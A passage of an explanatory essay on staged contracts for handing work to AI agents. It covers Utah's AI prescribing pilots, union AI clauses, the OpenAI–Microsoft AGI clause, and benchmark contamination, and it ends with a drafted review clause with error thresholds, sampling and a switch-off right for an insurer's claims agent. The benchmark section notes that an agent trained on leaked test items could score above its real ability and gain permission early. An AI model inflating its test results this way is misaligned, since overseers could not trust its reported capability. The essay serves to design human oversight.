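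The agreement rate could also overstate how well the AI system prescribes. The two physicians work independently of each other, but both are reviewing a prescription the system has already written, and they may approve one they would not have chosen. Asking one of them to prescribe first, without seeing the draft, would give a better measure. It would also show how often two physicians disagree. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether 95% is a demanding target.

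If the pilot has a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians must again review every prescription. A slow decline, say from 96% agreement to 91% over six months, would not trigger this return to full review, although the monthly reports should reveal it and the state can end the pilot at any time for any reason. If full review resumed, a company staffed to review 10% of prescriptions would suddenly need enough physicians to review ten times as many.

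Because of the minimum lengths, the pilot cannot reach the third stage before 28 December. Others can copy its design, but it has no results yet. One advantage over the insurance case is that patients can see when their skin isn't improving, whereas a wrongful refusal can go unnoticed. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients check in every week, and those who aren't improving move to a clinician.

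### How an earlier pilot changed its own test

Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic covers only renewals of existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter on 20 April 2026 complaining about how late it had learned of the agreement and calling for the pilot's suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. State officials refused the next day because the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

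Because the handover was staged, the state could answer critics who feared what the system would do alone by pointing out that it was not yet acting alone. The board has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals, and the state says board members helped develop the acne pilot.

The state also changed the test for leaving the first phase. Originally 250 renewals in total were enough. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250 and advances separately, and two drugs are no longer on the list. Under the old test, thyroid drugs could have advanced after only ten reviewed renewals if the other 240 had been for blood pressure. The new test requires more review, since ten groups would need 2,500 reviewed renewals instead of 250.

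The two pilots differ in who can change the terms. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) would let the office's director amend the company's plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. The acne agreement, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), requires every party to sign any change. Nolla can therefore block a tighter rule, and the state could respond only by cancelling the pilot. That is a strong threat, but carrying it out would also end the parts of the pilot that work.

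The acne agreement's provision for changes in the law contains a similar trap. If a new law makes a term unenforceable, the office can demand an amendment, and the old terms continue until the parties sign one. If they can't agree, the agreement ends when the law takes effect or when both sides accept that no amendment is possible, whichever is later. A company could delay that date by refusing to accept that no amendment is possible. Utah can tolerate this because it can cancel anyway, but an insurer that copied the wording without the right to cancel could be unable to end the agreement.

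### Agreements that expire on a fixed date

Unions have usually relied on an expiry date to reopen terms on technology. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the film and television studios, AI output does not count as literary material. Studios cannot require writers to use AI, and must tell them if material they are given came from AI. The 2023 agreement of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA requires studios to get an actor's consent for a digital replica and to give a reasonably specific description of how they will use it. The writers' terms ran until 1 May 2026 and the actors' until 30 June 2026.

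An expiry date is hard to dispute, and nobody has to prove that AI has improved. But the AI terms are then negotiated together with pay and health insurance, so a union may give up some control over AI for a better wage. The date may also come too late. The writers' agreement partly deals with this by entitling the guild to meet each studio at least twice a year to discuss the studio's use of generative AI. The guild can get information at those meetings, but the terms change only if both sides agree.

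The protections usually remain in place for a time after expiry. US labour law generally requires an employer to keep existing working conditions while it bargains over new ones, so the fallback is closer to the old boundary than to no boundary.

The 2018 contract for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went further and banned fully automated terminals and equipment for its whole term. It defined such equipment as machinery "devoid of human interaction". That definition does not cover a crane that stacks containers by itself while one person at a screen handles the last few feet, even if the crane replaces several operators. In June 2024 the dockworkers' union broke off contract talks over a gate system in Mobile, Alabama, that it said processed lorries without its members. The current contract, which followed a three-day strike that October, keeps the ban on full automation and runs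 until September 2030.

Six years may suit cranes, which are expensive and last for decades. If the claims company's supplier releases a new model every four months, a six-year term would cover 18 releases. An expiry date is useful to the two companies as a last resort, to ensure that somebody eventually reviews the boundary, but they also need ways to reopen it sooner.

### The clause on artificial general intelligence

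OpenAI and Microsoft tried to tie their contract to what AI could do. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it only technology that came before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

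The charter's definition works as a statement of purpose, but a contract has to specify who measures "most economically valuable work" and how. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test, under which AGI would be achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure, but it reflects commercial success more than intelligence, so a dull product with a billion customers could pass more easily than a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away. Because the test depended on what the systems were *able* to earn, the companies could still have argued over a forecast.

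In October 2025 they changed who would judge. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A great deal depended on the answer:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if AGI came earlier.

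The panel dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest, since OpenAI could no longer end its own payments by announcing AGI. It did not clarify the definition of AGI, and experts who disagree about that definition would probably still disagree on a panel. The third term arguably mattered more because it replaced the capability trigger with a date.

Six months later the companies made a similar change to OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that these would continue through 2030, with a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect. The new panel had apparently never ruled on a declaration.

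The companies described the change as a way to gain predictability, which seems to be what the clause lacked. Both had to plan billions of dollars of spending around an event whose date neither could predict and which one side would have profited from declaring. Smaller firms can make the same mistake. If the insurer's fee fell by $50,000 a month once the agent was "as accurate as an experienced adjuster", every review of accuracy would become a dispute about $600,000 a year. A capability trigger is safer if it changes the amount of human review but not the price.

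### When the test wears out

A precise test can also lose its value. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and for a time AI companies routinely reported their scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful as a test. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

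Suppose that in 2024 a bank and its software supplier had agreed that an AI agent could change the bank's code without review once it scored 95% on this benchmark. An agent that remembered answers from its training would have scored higher than its ability warranted, so it could have gained permission too early. Because faulty tests reject correct work, a good agent might never have reached 95%. Even a sound score would have been weak evidence of how well the agent could work on the bank's own code.

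Even a few leaked questions can matter. If an agent is right on 90% of new claims but has already seen a quarter of the test claims and gets all of those right, it will score 92.5%, enough to pass under a contract that requires 92%.

The two companies can reduce the danger by testing on their own recent claims, which no model has seen, and by using each claim only once. The supplier shouldn't keep the test claims. An adjuster has to spend time determining the correct answer for each claim, but public benchmarks also need correct answers, and the companies can't fix errors in those.

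Changing the model can also invalidate an old result. Arora and colleagues propose that a policy for AI agents set acceptance thresholds before an upgrade and include a procedure for returning to the earlier version. In their hospital example, clinicians must also approve the new model. The claims company can return to the earlier version only if the supplier still offers it, so its contract with the supplier should guarantee continued access.

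### Contracts for joint learning

In their 2009 article *Contracting for Innovation*, the law professors Ronald Gilson, Charles Sabel and Robert Scott studied companies with a similar difficulty. Two firms want to develop a product together, but neither can describe it yet, so they can't agree on a specification or a final price. They can still agree on how to work together until they know more.

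One of the article's examples is a research agreement between the drug companies Warner-Lambert and Ligand. Such contracts commit the firms to share what they learn and to meet regular milestones, at which they decide whether and how to continue. A joint committee usually has to agree unanimously, which gives each side a veto. Deadlocks go to senior managers, which limits the veto because committee members don't want to trouble their superiors with a weak objection. A company that repeatedly blocks progress also soon becomes known for it.

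Hold-up, where one partner demands an unfair share, becomes less likely as the work goes on. Each company learns how the other operates and would have to learn this again with a new partner, so a company that makes such a demand puts its own investment at risk too. Courts play a modest part, since they can tell whether a company withheld test results or refused to attend meetings without deciding what the product should have been.

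This suits the insurer and the claims company better than a trigger such as AGI, because they would review the agent's work every few months instead of having to predict it. However, much of what the companies learn concerns a particular model, which a supplier outside the committee can replace. A committee of two companies may also agree too easily, because both save money when the agent does more and no member represents the policyholder. The ICC's Article 25 leaves the decision on new claims to a tribunal, and the companies have a neutral who could at least check the evidence.

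### A review clause for the two companies

Suppose the claims company wants its agent to telephone builders and agree repair prices. The companies count a price as an error if it is more than 10% away from what an adjuster thought reasonable before seeing it. With those invented terms, they could add these paragraphs:

> (20) The companies must review the boundary every six months. Either may call an earlier review if the Claims Company proposes a new task or a new version of the Agent, if the law changes, or if a task returns to Stage 1. The Neutral may call one if policyholders' complaints suggest a repeated error. (21) The evidence is the Agent's error rate on the task in question, not its score on a public benchmark. An adjuster must decide each case before seeing the Agent's answer, and the Neutral must settle disagreements. (22) At Stage 1, a person must approve each action before it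 takes effect. At Stage 2, a person must check each action within a week, and at Stage 3, 200 actions a month, which the Neutral chooses at random. To leave Stage 1 or Stage 2, the Agent must complete 500 consecutive actions at that stage with no more than 10 errors. (23) The Neutral must confirm the count within ten working days. The Insurer then decides whether the task advances, and paragraph 16 applies if it refuses. Until it decides, the task stays at its present stage. (24) A task returns to Stage 1 on the same day if a monthly sample contains nine or more errors, or if one error causes serious harm. Neither company can prevent this. (25) The Insurer must itself be able to switch off the Agent's permission. When a task returns to Stage 1, the Insurer must do so, hold any unfinished payments, and have a person check what the Agent has done since its last satisfactory sample. (26) Whatever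 the Agent's error rate, a decision under paragraph 4 can be transferred to it only by a new signed agreement.

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. Paragraph 20 provides for periodic and event-triggered reviews, because constantly renegotiating the boundary would exhaust the people involved. At each six-monthly review, the companies must also recalculate the review threshold, which changes with error rates.

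An agent with a true error rate of 4% has about a 1% chance of passing Stage 1, while one with a rate of 1% has about a 99% chance. An agent at exactly 2% passes slightly more than half the time, which is hard to avoid with any fixed limit. Requiring consecutive actions stops the claims company from sending the agent only to easy-going builders during the test.

The limit for going back is looser, so that the task doesn't move back and forth between stages. If the true error rate stays at 2%, a monthly sample will contain nine or more errors about one month in fifty. If a new model raises the rate to 6%, the first sample has about an 85% chance of containing that many. Serious harm can send the task back before the next sample is checked.

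The first two stages require at least 1,000 checks, which cost $30,000 at the earlier figure of $30 each. That is reasonable for a task that saves hundreds of thousands of dollars over the life of the contract, but not for one that saves $20,000. The insurer also needs reserve staff in case the agent has to return to Stage 1. If the agent makes 1,000 calls a month and each check takes 15 minutes, checking the sample at Stage 3 takes 50 hours a month, while checking every call at Stage 1 takes 250.

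Under paragraph 26, people still decide on refusals whatever the test results, because the companies reserved those decisions on principle. People also still decide on reduced payments and fraud holds, although the companies reserved those decisions partly for accuracy and may later want to negotiate a separate test for them.

The hardest choice is how widely to define a task. If a sample contains 12 errors, all about roofs, the whole task returns to Stage 1, including calls about plaster and wiring that the agent handles well. Utah's change to the refill pilot suggests treating each kind of repair as a separate task from the start, but then each needs its own 500 calls. If the agent makes only 20 calls a month about roofs, the companies would do better to leave those calls to people, because the first stage alone would last more than two years and the supplier would replace the model several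 times before it ended.
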